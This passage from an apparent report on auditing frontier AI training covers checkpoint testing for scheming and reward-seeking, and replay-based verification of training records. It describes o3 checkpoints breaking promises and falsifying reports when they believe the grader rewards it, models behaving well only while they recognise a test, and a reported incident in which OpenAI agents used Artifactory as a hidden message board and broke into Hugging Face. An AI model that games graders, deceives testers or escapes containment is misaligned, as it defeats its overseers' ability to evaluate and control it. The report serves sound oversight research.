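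This argument is reasonable but unproven. Apollo Research says it is "very uncertain" about the third premise, though it thinks the premise likely, and argues that it would be enough for it to be plausible. That holds only if the burden of the assessments is small compared with the harm they might prevent. Unlike testing just before release, they can run alongside training and needn't delay anything. The larger burden on the developer is the exposure of its secrets. Apollo also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the demand for them.

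Apollo Research accepts that scheming might never be visible, and says that neither kind of testing would then be enough. A checkpoint, like the finished model, may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Testing a series of checkpoints reduces this problem, because the auditor needs only one at which the model already intends to scheme but is not yet good at recognising tests. There may be no such checkpoint if the model becomes good at recognising tests before it develops that intention.

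A second objection is that there is no agreed test for scheming. No one has yet seen a coherent schemer emerge in ordinary training, so, as Apollo Research concedes, it is unclear how to test for one even with perfect access. Early checkpoints are harder still to test because their training is unfinished. If a checkpoint obeys almost any instruction, including harmful ones, a test for scheming will mostly measure obedience and may miss subtler faults. Apollo recommends concentrating on gaming of the training process, power-seeking and the pursuit of long-term goals. A rise and fall in a tendency such as ignoring instructions may just mean that training is working as intended.

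Both objections limit how much an auditor can conclude from a clean result, but they don't justify disregarding a bad one. A checkpoint whose reasoning describes how to get through training with its goals intact is an important finding, however uncertain the theory behind the test is.

### The grader and the o3 checkpoints

The best published evidence from a frontier developer's checkpoints concerns reward-seeking, a simpler fault than scheming. During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do what its users and developer want, or it may learn to do whatever it believes will satisfy the grader, the program that scores its answers. It behaves the same either way as long as the two coincide. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to distinguish the two and applies it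 to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3.

Simply telling the model in a prompt what the grader prefers doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one transcript the model sided with the users on the ground that graders would reward this. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite.
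2. They trained one copy of the checkpoint on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and counted how often each did the thing in question.

The measure is the gap in log-odds between the two copies:

gap = ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂/(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ is the rate of the behaviour when the model believes the grader favours it, and p₂ is the rate when it believes the grader opposes it and the other authority favours it. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

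Most of the experiments used trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, because no answer is right and any shift must come from the implanted belief. Besides the grader, the authorities were the model's users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Each checkpoint needed 36 retrained copies. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two of the other authorities, which suggests that the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more suggestible. Of the four task sets used throughout the study, the rise was clear in two and mixed in the others.

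The next test covers something more important than quotation marks. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it.

| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
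| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The same pattern appeared in a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports. By the late checkpoint, then, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. These checkpoints came from a capabilities-focused run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

An auditor with only the late checkpoint could have measured the 87 and the 9 percent, but could not have known that reinforcement learning had widened the gap. On a separate set of tests, Højmark and colleagues found that 30 to 32 percent of transcripts mentioned the grader at both the early and late checkpoints. An auditor who only searched the reasoning for such mentions would have seen almost no change and might have missed the trend.

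The study is limited to one run of one model, and mostly to short programming tasks. The method took many attempts to get working, and on a new model, a result of zero could mean either that the model ignores the grader or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It identified the right authority in most cases, but for the model trained to please users, it failed on three of four task sets. A more capable future model might also notice that someone had implanted a belief.

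The study only weakly supports Apollo's third premise. The premise requires a tendency that becomes harder to see during training, but the tendency in the study grew and was plainest at the end. Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues cite, provides somewhat better support. In that work, reasoning about graders that appeared in the model's internal activations but not in its text grew over training. Still, neither result shows a fault that an auditor could have caught halfway through training but would have missed in the final model.

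Four checkpoints are too few to look for such a fault. If they are evenly spread over a run, a behaviour that appears at a random time and lasts for 5 percent of the run has a 10 to 20 percent chance of being present at one of them, depending on whether the first and last checkpoints are at the very ends. Testing more checkpoints would not be expensive. For the example model, training one copy on 20 million tokens of documents takes 6×10^19 FLOP, or $83 at the usual rates. Training all 36 copies for each of 21 checkpoints would cost about $63,000. Testing them as thoroughly as the researchers did would cost about $160,000 more if each answer took 5,000 tokens. The obstacle is access, since the auditor needs permission to retrain every checkpoint.

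### Runs that anyone can examine

Outsiders can't repeat the o3 study, because only OpenAI has the checkpoints, but they can practise on fully open runs, whose developers publish both the checkpoints and the data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, set the precedent in 2023 with Pythia, the model family that includes the mislabelled model from the last section. It released 154 checkpoints for each model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. The closely spaced early checkpoints are useful because a model changes fastest at the start of pretraining.

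The Pythia paper used this series to date a change that the final models alone would not have revealed. After about 65,000 steps, 45 percent of the way through training, accuracy on certain tasks began to depend on how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data. This happened in the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Connecting the behaviour to the data required access to both the models and the training data.

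Pythia is of limited use for the questions in this section, because its largest model has 12 billion parameters and none of its models went through reinforcement learning. OLMo 3, which the nonprofit institute Ai2 released in November 2025, is more useful because it includes data and checkpoints from post-training as well as pretraining, for models of up to 32 billion parameters. An auditor could rehearse on a run like this. A colleague would repeat part of the post-training, planting a fault at a random point, and the auditor would try to locate it by testing checkpoints. A method that fails this exercise is unlikely to do better at a frontier developer. Passing is weaker evidence, because OLMo 3's largest model is a sixteenth the size of the example model and may be incapable of the behaviours that cause most concern.

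### The Hugging Face incident

Testing checkpoints after the run can explain how a model came to misbehave, but some harm happens before the final model exists. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during safety testing. According to OpenAI's own report, described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's agents had turned Artifactory, a tool for storing software, into an improvised message board and later used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

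Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It must be right about the timing, since an auditor who arrives shortly before release can't prevent a break-in that has already happened. Axios quotes Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, drawing the general conclusion that if a model is both clever and misaligned, the damage will start before release, while the developer is still training it or testing it in-house.

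Testing earlier checkpoints might not have caught the problem. The models broke out during a safety test, and an auditor who tests 21 checkpoints of a capable model instead of one creates more opportunities for a breakout, so each test needs secure containment. The early signals also seem to have been in the agents' activity on OpenAI's systems, where someone reading activity logs would have been more likely to notice them than someone comparing scores. The incident is a good argument for having an auditor present during development, which is how Apollo uses it, but a weaker one for testing checkpoints.

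### Who runs the tests

An auditor can test checkpoints either by sending the developer a fixed set of tests to run or by getting direct access to each checkpoint from the developer through an interface.

| | Developer runs the tests | Auditor runs the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Following up a surprising result | Takes another round of test code | Possible at once |
| Developer's main worry | Outside code on its systems; bulk leaks of the model's reasoning | Bulk leaks of the model's reasoning |
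| How a dishonest developer could cheat | Alter or drop answers; run the tests on another model | Connect the auditor to another model |

Apollo Research considers tests run by the auditor strictly more useful, because the auditor can adapt the tests in response to the results. In the earlier example of cheating on programming tasks, an auditor with direct access could change the task slightly and see within minutes whether the model still edits the test file, while an auditor who depends on the developer might wait days for each variation.

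Developers worry about sharing the model's reasoning because a competitor could train its own model on it. That would take a great deal of text, so Apollo suggests that the auditor work on machines the developer controls, with a limit on how much data can leave them. Alternatively, the developer could run the auditor's tests itself, after coding agents scan the code for anything harmful. Apollo thinks developers can and should start doing this right away. This is a sensible start and may be enough to catch honest errors. It offers little to an auditor who suspects deception, because the developer reads the tests in advance and reports the results itself.

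Direct access takes more of the developer's hardware. The example model's weights fill about 16 H100s, which stay occupied even while the auditor is thinking. At $2 an hour each, they cost about $5,400 a week. That is a trivial amount for a frontier developer, but outside testers told Axios that they often share a single connection with a usage cap, which they reach quickly. A developer that limits access to the final model in this way will need a different arrangement for auditors to examine 21 checkpoints.

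OpenAI has begun to try an embedded evaluation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. One of their questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer has to be able to make before it can safely continue, and this question corresponds to the first. Checkpoint tests alone can't answer it. They can show that a model games the auditor's tests, but the auditor needs the training data to determine whether training rewarded the model for doing so.

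The scope of the pilot is already in dispute. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. In December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI took the assignment to cover "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Partial coverage would limit checkpoint testing however closely spaced the checkpoints are. If an auditor sees 30 percent of post-training, a brief episode at a random time has about a 70 percent chance of falling outside that part.

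### Missing and substituted checkpoints

Nothing in a checkpoint proves that it came from the claimed run. The file contains weights, and the developer can change the step number and date attached to it. Suppose the example model was cheating at step 12,000 of post-training. A dishonest developer could take the harmless checkpoint from step 11,000, train it a little further on innocuous data and label the result "step 12,000", and the auditor's curve would show nothing unusual.

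A series of checkpoints also doesn't prove that it is complete, so even an honest developer can mislead an auditor. When something goes wrong in training, engineers often return to an earlier checkpoint, change the data or the grader, and continue from there. The checkpoints that led to the final model then form an unbroken history of its weights, but the auditor can't tell from them that the first attempt produced a cheating model, or that the developer tried four remedies before the cheating stopped showing up. The number of attempts matters because a developer that keeps adjusting until its tests come out clean may have selected a model that passes those tests rather than one that doesn't cheat. To learn about abandoned attempts, the auditor has to see the developer's record of its decisions.

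Two checks that take little compute can detect crude substitutions. The weights of neighbouring checkpoints should be closer together than those of distant ones, so a file from an unrelated run would stand out. For pretraining, an auditor with a trustworthy record of the data order could also adapt the lineage test from the last section, since a checkpoint should show no trace of the order of data used after it was saved. A substitute made from a genuine neighbouring checkpoint might pass both checks.

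A developer can make it harder to substitute checkpoints by giving the auditor a commitment to each one, such as a cryptographic hash, on a fixed schedule during the run. The auditor can then see if any are missing, and can choose which checkpoints to test after receiving the commitments. Commitments make later changes to the files detectable, but they don't show that the stated training turned each checkpoint into the next. To check that, someone has to rerun some of the training steps between them.

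## Re-running sampled segments of the training run

An auditor can check whether the stated training turned one checkpoint into the next by loading the first checkpoint, repeating the recorded steps and comparing the result with the second. This is called replay. Each replayed step takes as much computing as the original, so the auditor repeats only a sample of the million steps in the example run. A small sample can still reveal a lot about the whole run, provided the developer has to fix its entire record before it learns which parts the auditor will pick.

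Replay at frontier scale is possible, at least for the developer. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google used it to find chips that silently produced wrong numbers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that during a later run, Google repeated about 0.25 percent of steps because their metrics looked suspicious, and that 6 percent of those replays revealed real hardware errors. In the example run, 0.25 percent would be 2,500 steps. An auditor's task is harder, because Google repeated each step immediately, with all the data and software in place, and had no reason to distrust its own records.

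### The protocol

1. Before training, the developer commits to the code, the settings, the random seeds and the data in the order of use. The auditor receives only hashes.
2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint, including the optimizer state, at the end of every segment of, say, 100 steps, and sends the auditor its hash.
3. Once the auditor holds these commitments, they draw some segments at random.
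4. For each drawn segment, the developer supplies the checkpoints at both ends and the data used between them, and the auditor checks these files against the hashes.
5. The auditor loads the starting checkpoint, runs the 100 steps and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end, allowing for small numerical differences.

The order of steps 2 and 3 is essential. If the developer knew in advance which 300 segments the auditor would check, it would only need to be honest about those 300.

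Each segment must also start from the checkpoint where the previous one ended. Otherwise a developer could present genuine segments from one run and the finished weights of another. *OVIG* (2026), a replay scheme, enforces this by having the developer commit to a single sequence of checkpoints. The auditor can check that all 10,000 segments connect by comparing hashes, which takes almost no compute. The first checkpoint must match the declared starting weights, and the last must match the finished model.

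The developer does not have to reveal all its data either. It can arrange the hashes of its documents in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs until only one hash remains. That hash commits the developer to the whole collection. If there are 40 billion documents, the developer can later prove that any one of them is in the collection by supplying about 36 other hashes.

The auditor needs control of the machines that run the replay. On machines that only the developer controls, a dishonest developer could return a copy of the committed end checkpoint without computing anything. But the developer will not want its weights and data to leave its premises. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer would load the real files there, and only the verdict would leave the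 cluster.

### Where the method comes from

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced segment replay as a way to settle who owns a model. Someone who has stolen the finished weights has no record of the training. Jia and colleagues argued that faking a convincing record would take at least as much computing as training the model. They tested the method on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, which have roughly 0.3 million and 25 million parameters.

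Their experiments also show why the segments have to be short. Repeating the smaller classifier's whole training run with the same starting weights and data order produced a model almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. The difference was negligible when they restarted from the recorded weights at every step.

Jia and colleagues replayed the segments with the largest weight changes, because errors in a forged record should be easiest to see there. A developer who knows this rule can keep the weight changes in its falsified segments small, so an auditor should draw at least part of the sample at random. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which covers fine-tuning by an outside contractor, traces the combination of commitments and random draws to VeriML, another system from 2021. The auditor can use the rest of the budget on segments that look odd. For example, if the checkpoint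 tests in the last section traced a behaviour to a particular 50 steps of post-training, the auditor would want to replay those steps.

Verification is harder in an audit than in an ownership dispute because the developer really did train the model and has the true record to work from. Shavit points out that the developer might use more compute to disguise the run than it used for the original training. Shavit was writing about governments that want to enforce rules on training, including rules agreed between countries. The paper defines the replay protocol they would need, but leaves open the problem of finding one that is both efficient and provably hard to fool.

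In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud studied how to verify which data a developer had used. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens, and also examined public checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. Their main contribution was a set of tests that require little compute and that an auditor can apply to every segment.

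Replay then became a standard part of proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors re-run parts of a country's declared computing jobs in a data centre that all parties trust, though it calls such a facility "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines replay with physical measurements, such as a data centre's power draw. The measurements indicate how much computing took place, and replay tests whether the declared jobs account for it.

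Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* drops the requirement for chips that both sides trust. Each side would repeat the sampled computation on its own hardware inside the developer's facility, and no verdict would leave the facility until the two agreed. A company and an auditor in the same country have less to fear from each other than two rival states do, so they could probably use a simpler arrangement.

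The experiments have remained small. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines occasional replays with quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, November 2026) presents a system designed for scientists who want to check each other's training runs.

| Work | Purpose | Largest model in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Settling who owns a model | about 25 million parameters |
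| Choi and colleagues | Verifying the training data | 1 billion (124 million for models they trained) |
| Liu and Sharma | Certifying training, data and test results | 2 billion |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Checking scientific work | 500,000 |

The example model is 250 times as large as the largest of these. The arithmetic of sampling is the same at any size, but honest replays may not agree closely enough on tens of thousands of chips.

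### How many segments to replay

If a share s of the segments is false and the auditor replays k of them, drawn at random, the chance of drawing at least one false segment is about

1 − (1 − s)^k.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this formula on runs in which the trainer had skipped the last part of training and made up the record for it. They replayed ten segments per run. With 10 percent of the run made up, the formula predicts that 35 percent of runs will escape detection, and between 31 and 49 percent did, depending on the type of model. With 30 percent made up, 2 to 4 percent escaped, and with half made up, none did. Statistical tests on the reported training metrics were almost useless here, because the trainer had copied them from real training.

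In one of the runs that escaped detection, the auditor drew a false segment, but the first 35 of its 50 steps were genuine, so its end point was close enough to pass. The formula assumes that the auditor will always detect a false segment by replaying it, but detection depends on how strict the comparison is.

The example run divides into 10,000 segments of 100 steps each. The table shows how many segments the auditor has to replay for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one. Each step costs about $167 to replay.

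| False segments | Segments to replay | Share of the run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 29 | 0.3% | $0.5 million |
| 100 (1%) | 300 | 3% | $5 million |
| 10 (0.1%) | 2,600 | 26% | $43 million |
| 1 (0.01%) | 9,500 | 95% | $160 million |

The second row is a reasonable target. The segments don't depend on one another, so the auditor can replay them in any order on a much smaller cluster than the original. With 5,000 chips, 300 segments would take about three weeks.

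With 300 replays, the auditor has a 3 percent chance of finding a single altered segment. That is a serious gap, because some alterations are small. The 250 planted documents of the earlier data-poisoning experiments would fit easily into a single 40-million-token step. Even if the developer spread them over ten segments, the replays would miss all ten about three times in four. Random replay is good at detecting large falsifications, such as a record that omits or replaces a tenth of the training.

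Cankaya argues that sampling can still deter a developer who needs to stay undetected, since a single failure exposes it. Deterrence depends on the penalty as well as the odds of being caught. A 3 percent risk may deter a company that would lose its licence, but not one that would pay a small fine.

### The cost of storage

Replay needs a full checkpoint at the start of every segment. At 12 bytes per parameter (four for the weight and eight for the optimizer's two running averages), a checkpoint of the example model takes up 6 terabytes. Keeping all 10,000 checkpoints takes 60 petabytes of storage, which costs $1.2 million a month at the $20 per terabyte assumed earlier.

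Shorter segments make replay cheaper and storage more expensive. With segments of 10 steps, the auditor still needs about 300 of them to detect a 1 percent falsified share, so the replay costs only $0.5 million. But there are now 100,000 checkpoints, which take up 600 petabytes and cost $12 million a month. For segments of ℓ steps and an archive kept for m months, the total cost is roughly

$50,000 × ℓ + $120 million × m/ℓ,

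which is lowest when ℓ is about 49√m. If the developer keeps the archive for two months, the best length is about 70 steps and the total is $7 million, or 4 percent of the cost of the run. Shavit thought that developers would accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than one of 20 percent.

This sum leaves out the case where a developer alters isolated steps scattered over the run. Short segments will miss more of these steps, because the chance of catching any one of them equals the share of the run that the auditor replays. That chance falls from 3 percent with 100-step segments to 0.3 percent with 10-step ones.

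### Drawing segments while the run is under way

The auditor never uses most of the stored checkpoints. The developer could delete these early if it knew which ones they were, so Nguyen and colleagues' system samples the segments during training. The developer commits to the checkpoints from one pass through the data, then learns which segments the auditor wants and deletes the other checkpoints. This cut peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

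For the example run, the developer could do this every 10,000 steps, or about every 17 hours. The auditor would draw about three of the 100 segments in each block. The developer would store 600 terabytes for the current block, plus the checkpoints at both ends of every segment drawn so far. Those checkpoints would take up at most 3.6 petabytes if the developer keeps them all until the end, bringing the total to about 4 petabytes instead of 60.

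The savings make short segments affordable. With 10-step segments and a draw every 1,000 steps, the developer still needs about 4 petabytes of storage, and the replay costs $0.5 million. The main burden is then writing checkpoints at 6 terabytes a minute, which could slow the run.

If the auditor has promised exactly 300 draws and announces them block by block, the developer can count them and know after the 300th that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that the auditor instead decide on each segment separately, with the same small probability each time. At 3 percent per segment, the total comes to about 300 but could be 280 or 320, and the developer can't use past draws to predict future ones. If 100 segments are false, the chance of missing all of them is 0.97^100, or just under 5 percent.

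The auditor has to be engaged before the run starts, because the two sides must first agree on the segment length, the format of the records and the method of drawing segments. Someone also has to receive each commitment on time and respond with a draw. A public ledger and a public source of random numbers could automate this, but the developer would still need to set them up in advance.

An auditor who arrives after training can use only the records the developer kept. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the run has only 1,000 segments. To detect falsification in 1 percent of them, the auditor would need to replay about 260, or 26 percent of the run, which would cost $43 million. The developer could still have rewritten the whole record after training, because it gave no one a commitment to that record during the run.

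### Making a false record harder to build

Forged records have passed some early replay schemes, so an auditor should combine random replay with other checks.

The first of these is a cheap test of every segment. Choi and colleagues found that a language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they measure

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

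On average, M is highest at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on the document, then slowly falls. If a segment's declared data show no such peak, the model probably did not train on them at that point. The test only requires running the model, which takes much less compute than training it. Sampling 1 percent of the data in every segment would cost about 1.3 percent as much as the original training, or $2.2 million for the example run. A smaller sample may be enough, because 1 percent of a 100-step segment is already 40 million tokens.

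In the GPT-2 experiments, this test could detect that a developer had left out even a small part of the declared data. It also detected when two runs had been joined, because after the join the model showed no memorization of data from earlier segments. Replaying randomly chosen segments would probably miss such a join, since only one segment is false. The effect was clearer in larger models, but weaker towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

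The test cannot reveal undeclared extra data, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to try. The auditor can detect large additions by measuring how far the weights move during each segment, which also takes little compute. In the GPT-2 experiments, the weights moved noticeably further in a segment with 50 percent more text of the same kind, or with only 5 percent more data from a different source (program code). Choi and colleagues acknowledge that smaller additions would go undetected, and that their method therefore cannot yet find copyright violations or planted backdoors.

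These tests need every checkpoint, so they conflict with early deletion unless the auditor runs them on each block before the developer deletes it.

A second countermeasure is to stop the developer from choosing the order of the data. A developer that can choose both the documents and their order has more freedom to build a false record that survives replay. Choi and colleagues therefore compute the random seed from a hash of the dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the shuffle, so changing a single character in one document produces an entirely different order. An auditor could achieve much the same by supplying a random number after the developer has committed to the data. Developers who save their best data for the end of training can shuffle only within each stage, so they keep some control over the order.

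Baker and colleagues list further constraints. The losses of successive checkpoints should follow a scaling law. The training code should have the plain structure of gradient descent, so that it can't secretly load weights computed elsewhere. Limits on the developer's unexplained computing would leave it less compute for constructing a false record. Nobody has shown that any set of these constraints is sufficient. Shavit adds that inspectors can keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, and apply them only after the developer has committed to its record.

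### What a pass supports

Suppose the auditor replays 300 segments of the example run, all of them match, every join is correct, and the tests that need little compute find nothing unusual. The auditor can then be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the segments are false, as long as no unknown method of forgery was used.

Replay strengthens the lineage claim more than any other. An unbroken chain of commitments connects the starting weights to the last checkpoint, and replay shows that the declared training accounts for nearly all of the path between them. The chain has to begin with random weights. Jia and colleagues found that a standard statistical test could distinguish ResNet-20 from a freshly initialised model after an average of seven training steps, and ResNet-50 after one. Deriving the starting weights from an agreed seed is even safer. If the developer started from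 an older model, the auditor also needs a verified record for that model.

Replay gives a lower bound on the compute claim. If at least 99 percent of the steps took place, the run used at least 1.19×10^26 FLOP. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer wanting to exaggerate its compute could declare operations that don't affect the result and never perform them, so the auditor should count only operations that do affect it.

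Replay also makes it difficult to understate the computing used within the declared run. A developer that reported 33 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion to stay under the Californian threshold would have a record showing 825,000 steps for a model that took a million. Removing the other 175,000 steps in one block would leave a conspicuous jump in the weights, while removing them evenly across the run would make every replayed segment fail. Replay does not make it harder to hide computing done outside the declared run.

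For the data claim, replay can help to settle whether the developer applied its filter for dangerous biology text to this run, which small models could not do. The auditor can run the filter on all 300 replayed segments, which contain 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.2 billion documents if each has 1,000 tokens. If the filter flags nothing and the data order was random, the declared data as a whole probably contain fewer than 100 documents that it should have removed. This estimate doesn't cover undeclared data in the segments that nobody replayed, or dangerous documents that the filter fails to recognise. Liu and Sharma's system is designed to answer exact queries about whether particular data were used or left out.

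For claims about the training procedure, a re-run that passes shows that the committed code and settings produced the sampled checkpoints. The auditor still has to read the code to find out what it does.

Replay does not show how the data were made or what happened after the last committed checkpoint. If the developer generated a trillion tokens with another model, replay confirms that the example model trained on them but gives no information about the other model or the computing it used. A week of fine-tuning after the last checkpoint could change the model's behaviour, so the auditor has to compare that checkpoint with the model that customers use. Developers often convert weights to a lower precision before serving them, which changes the hash, and the auditor would then need to repeat the conversion to make the comparison.

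Undeclared runs are the largest gap. A developer could pass every check on the example run while training a second, more dangerous model that it never mentions. Shavit proposes inspecting the chips to find such runs. Each chip would save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random times, about once every ten days, and inspectors would visit a random selection of chips and ask for a training record that explains each fingerprint. By Shavit's formula, an inspector would have to examine about 130 chips a year at a company with 100,000 H100s to have a 90 percent chance of catching a secret run as large as the example run. That number is encouragingly small, but the scheme depends on chips running tamper-resistant logging software and on a complete list of who owns which chips.

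### Reinforcement learning

Replay works best for pretraining, where the developer can finalize all the data in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data during the run. The answers used at step 5,000 come from the model at about step 5,000, so the developer cannot commit to them before the run or shuffle them with a seed derived from the whole dataset. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning for this reason, and Shavit found no obvious way to extend advance commitments to it.

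The developer can still commit to each batch of answers and scores before it updates the weights. An auditor could then split the replay of a segment into three parts:

- **The update:** given the recorded answers and scores, do the declared steps lead to the next checkpoint? This is the same as replay in pretraining.
- **The scores:** does the committed grader give the recorded answers the recorded scores? This is easy if the grader is a program that runs tests, but harder if it is another model or a person.
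- **The answers:** did the model write them? The auditor can generate some again from the saved checkpoint and random seeds, or calculate how probable that checkpoint would have found the recorded text.

The last part is the hardest. An agent's answer may depend on web pages that have changed, or on tools that return something different each time, so the auditor needs a recording of everything the model saw. Fast training systems also generate some answers with slightly older weights, so the developer has to record which weights produced each answer. Even if every answer is genuine, the developer might have generated ten times as many as it recorded and kept those that suited it. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the developer generated the data for signs of this, but offer no tested method.

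Sampling is also less efficient here because post-training is short. With 20,000 steps and segments of 100, there are only 200 segments, and if 1 percent are falsified, the auditor would have to replay about 155 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding one of the two. Short segments are clearly the better choice. With 10-step segments, replaying about 280 out of 2,000, or 14 percent of post-training, would give the same chance, and the checkpoints would take up 12 petabytes.

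These difficulties affect the claims that matter most for safety. If the developer says it penalised deception during reinforcement learning, the auditor can re-run the committed grader on recorded answers and see whether deceptive ones lost points. This gives direct evidence about the procedure, which no test of the finished model can provide. But it covers only the batches the developer recorded, and the auditor must be able to recognise deceptive answers that the grader misses.

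## Deciding whether a re-run matches the record

If the auditor replays 100 steps of the example run and gets weights that differ slightly from the recorded checkpoint, the developer may have cheated, or the two sets of chips may have rounded differently. Accepting small differences leaves room for small manipulations, but requiring an exact match will lead the auditor to accuse honest developers who didn't build their runs to be exactly repeatable.

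### Why honest replays differ

Computers store fractions in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. In the 64-bit version, which keeps about 16 digits,

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1.

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to change 10^20, so rounding removes it. In the second, the large numbers cancel first. Training often uses 16-bit numbers, which have two or three significant digits, and adds up thousands of products to get a single value inside the model. The order of addition therefore constantly affects the last digits.

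The order of addition depends partly on the chip. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that chips differ in the number and size of their computing units, so software divides the same multiplication differently on each. The order also depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on a chip. Software libraries choose among several kernels for the same operation based on the size of the job. *Detent* (2026) notes that the routine for adding up results across chips also varies with the amount of data the chips send. An auditor who replays the example run on 5,000 chips instead of 50,000 gives each chip ten times as much of the batch, which changes the order of addition unless the auditor copies the original division of work.

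Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced most of the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt to servers that process requests in batches of varying size. The lab sent one prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026). In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences changed the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model by up to 9 percent, depending on the batch size and the number and type of chips. The batch size is recorded in pretraining, so this source of variation matters mainly for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data on servers that vary the batch size.

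In training, each step starts from the slightly different weights that the previous step produced, so differences can build on one another. If rounding adds a difference r at every step, and training enlarges the existing difference by a fraction g, the total after t steps is

r × [(1 + g)^t − 1] / g.

With an illustrative g of 1 percent, the difference is about 170r after 100 steps and 2 million r after 1,000. Real growth is less regular, but Srivastava and colleagues found that copies of a model trained on different types of chip drifted steadily apart, while repeated runs on the same type gave identical weights. Replay limits the drift because each segment starts from a recorded checkpoint.

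### Setting a tolerance

The auditor can choose a threshold by measuring how much honest replays differ. This doesn't require trusting the developer's record. The auditor loads one checkpoint, runs the same steps on several types of hardware, and compares the results with one another. Honest segments will rarely exceed a threshold set just above the largest difference. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets a dishonest developer deviate further from the record without being caught.

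*OVIG*, the replay scheme for outsourced fine-tuning, has the best evidence on this trade-off. It compares gradients instead of weights, because steps such as clipping (capping the size of an update) can hide a manipulation in the weights. The calibration works as follows:

1. Run the declared training honestly for a few segments.
2. Replay each segment on ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD.
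3. Compute the gradient at the original end point and at the replayed one, on the same batch, and record the difference for each parameter.
4. Take the largest difference found for each parameter, and set a limit at each of a series of percentiles of these differences.

A replayed segment passes only if its differences are below the limit at every percentile. This is stricter than a limit on the overall distance, under which a large change to a few parameters could go unnoticed.

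In the main test of honest runs, *OVIG* set its limits from the first 100 steps and then checked the next 3,000. It wrongly rejected at most 0.433 percent of steps. For the other tests, it tripled the limits as a safety margin. When it reused limits from one setting in another, it wrongly rejected 0.055 percent of segments on average and 1.1 percent in the worst case, where limits from a mathematics dataset were applied to general instructions.

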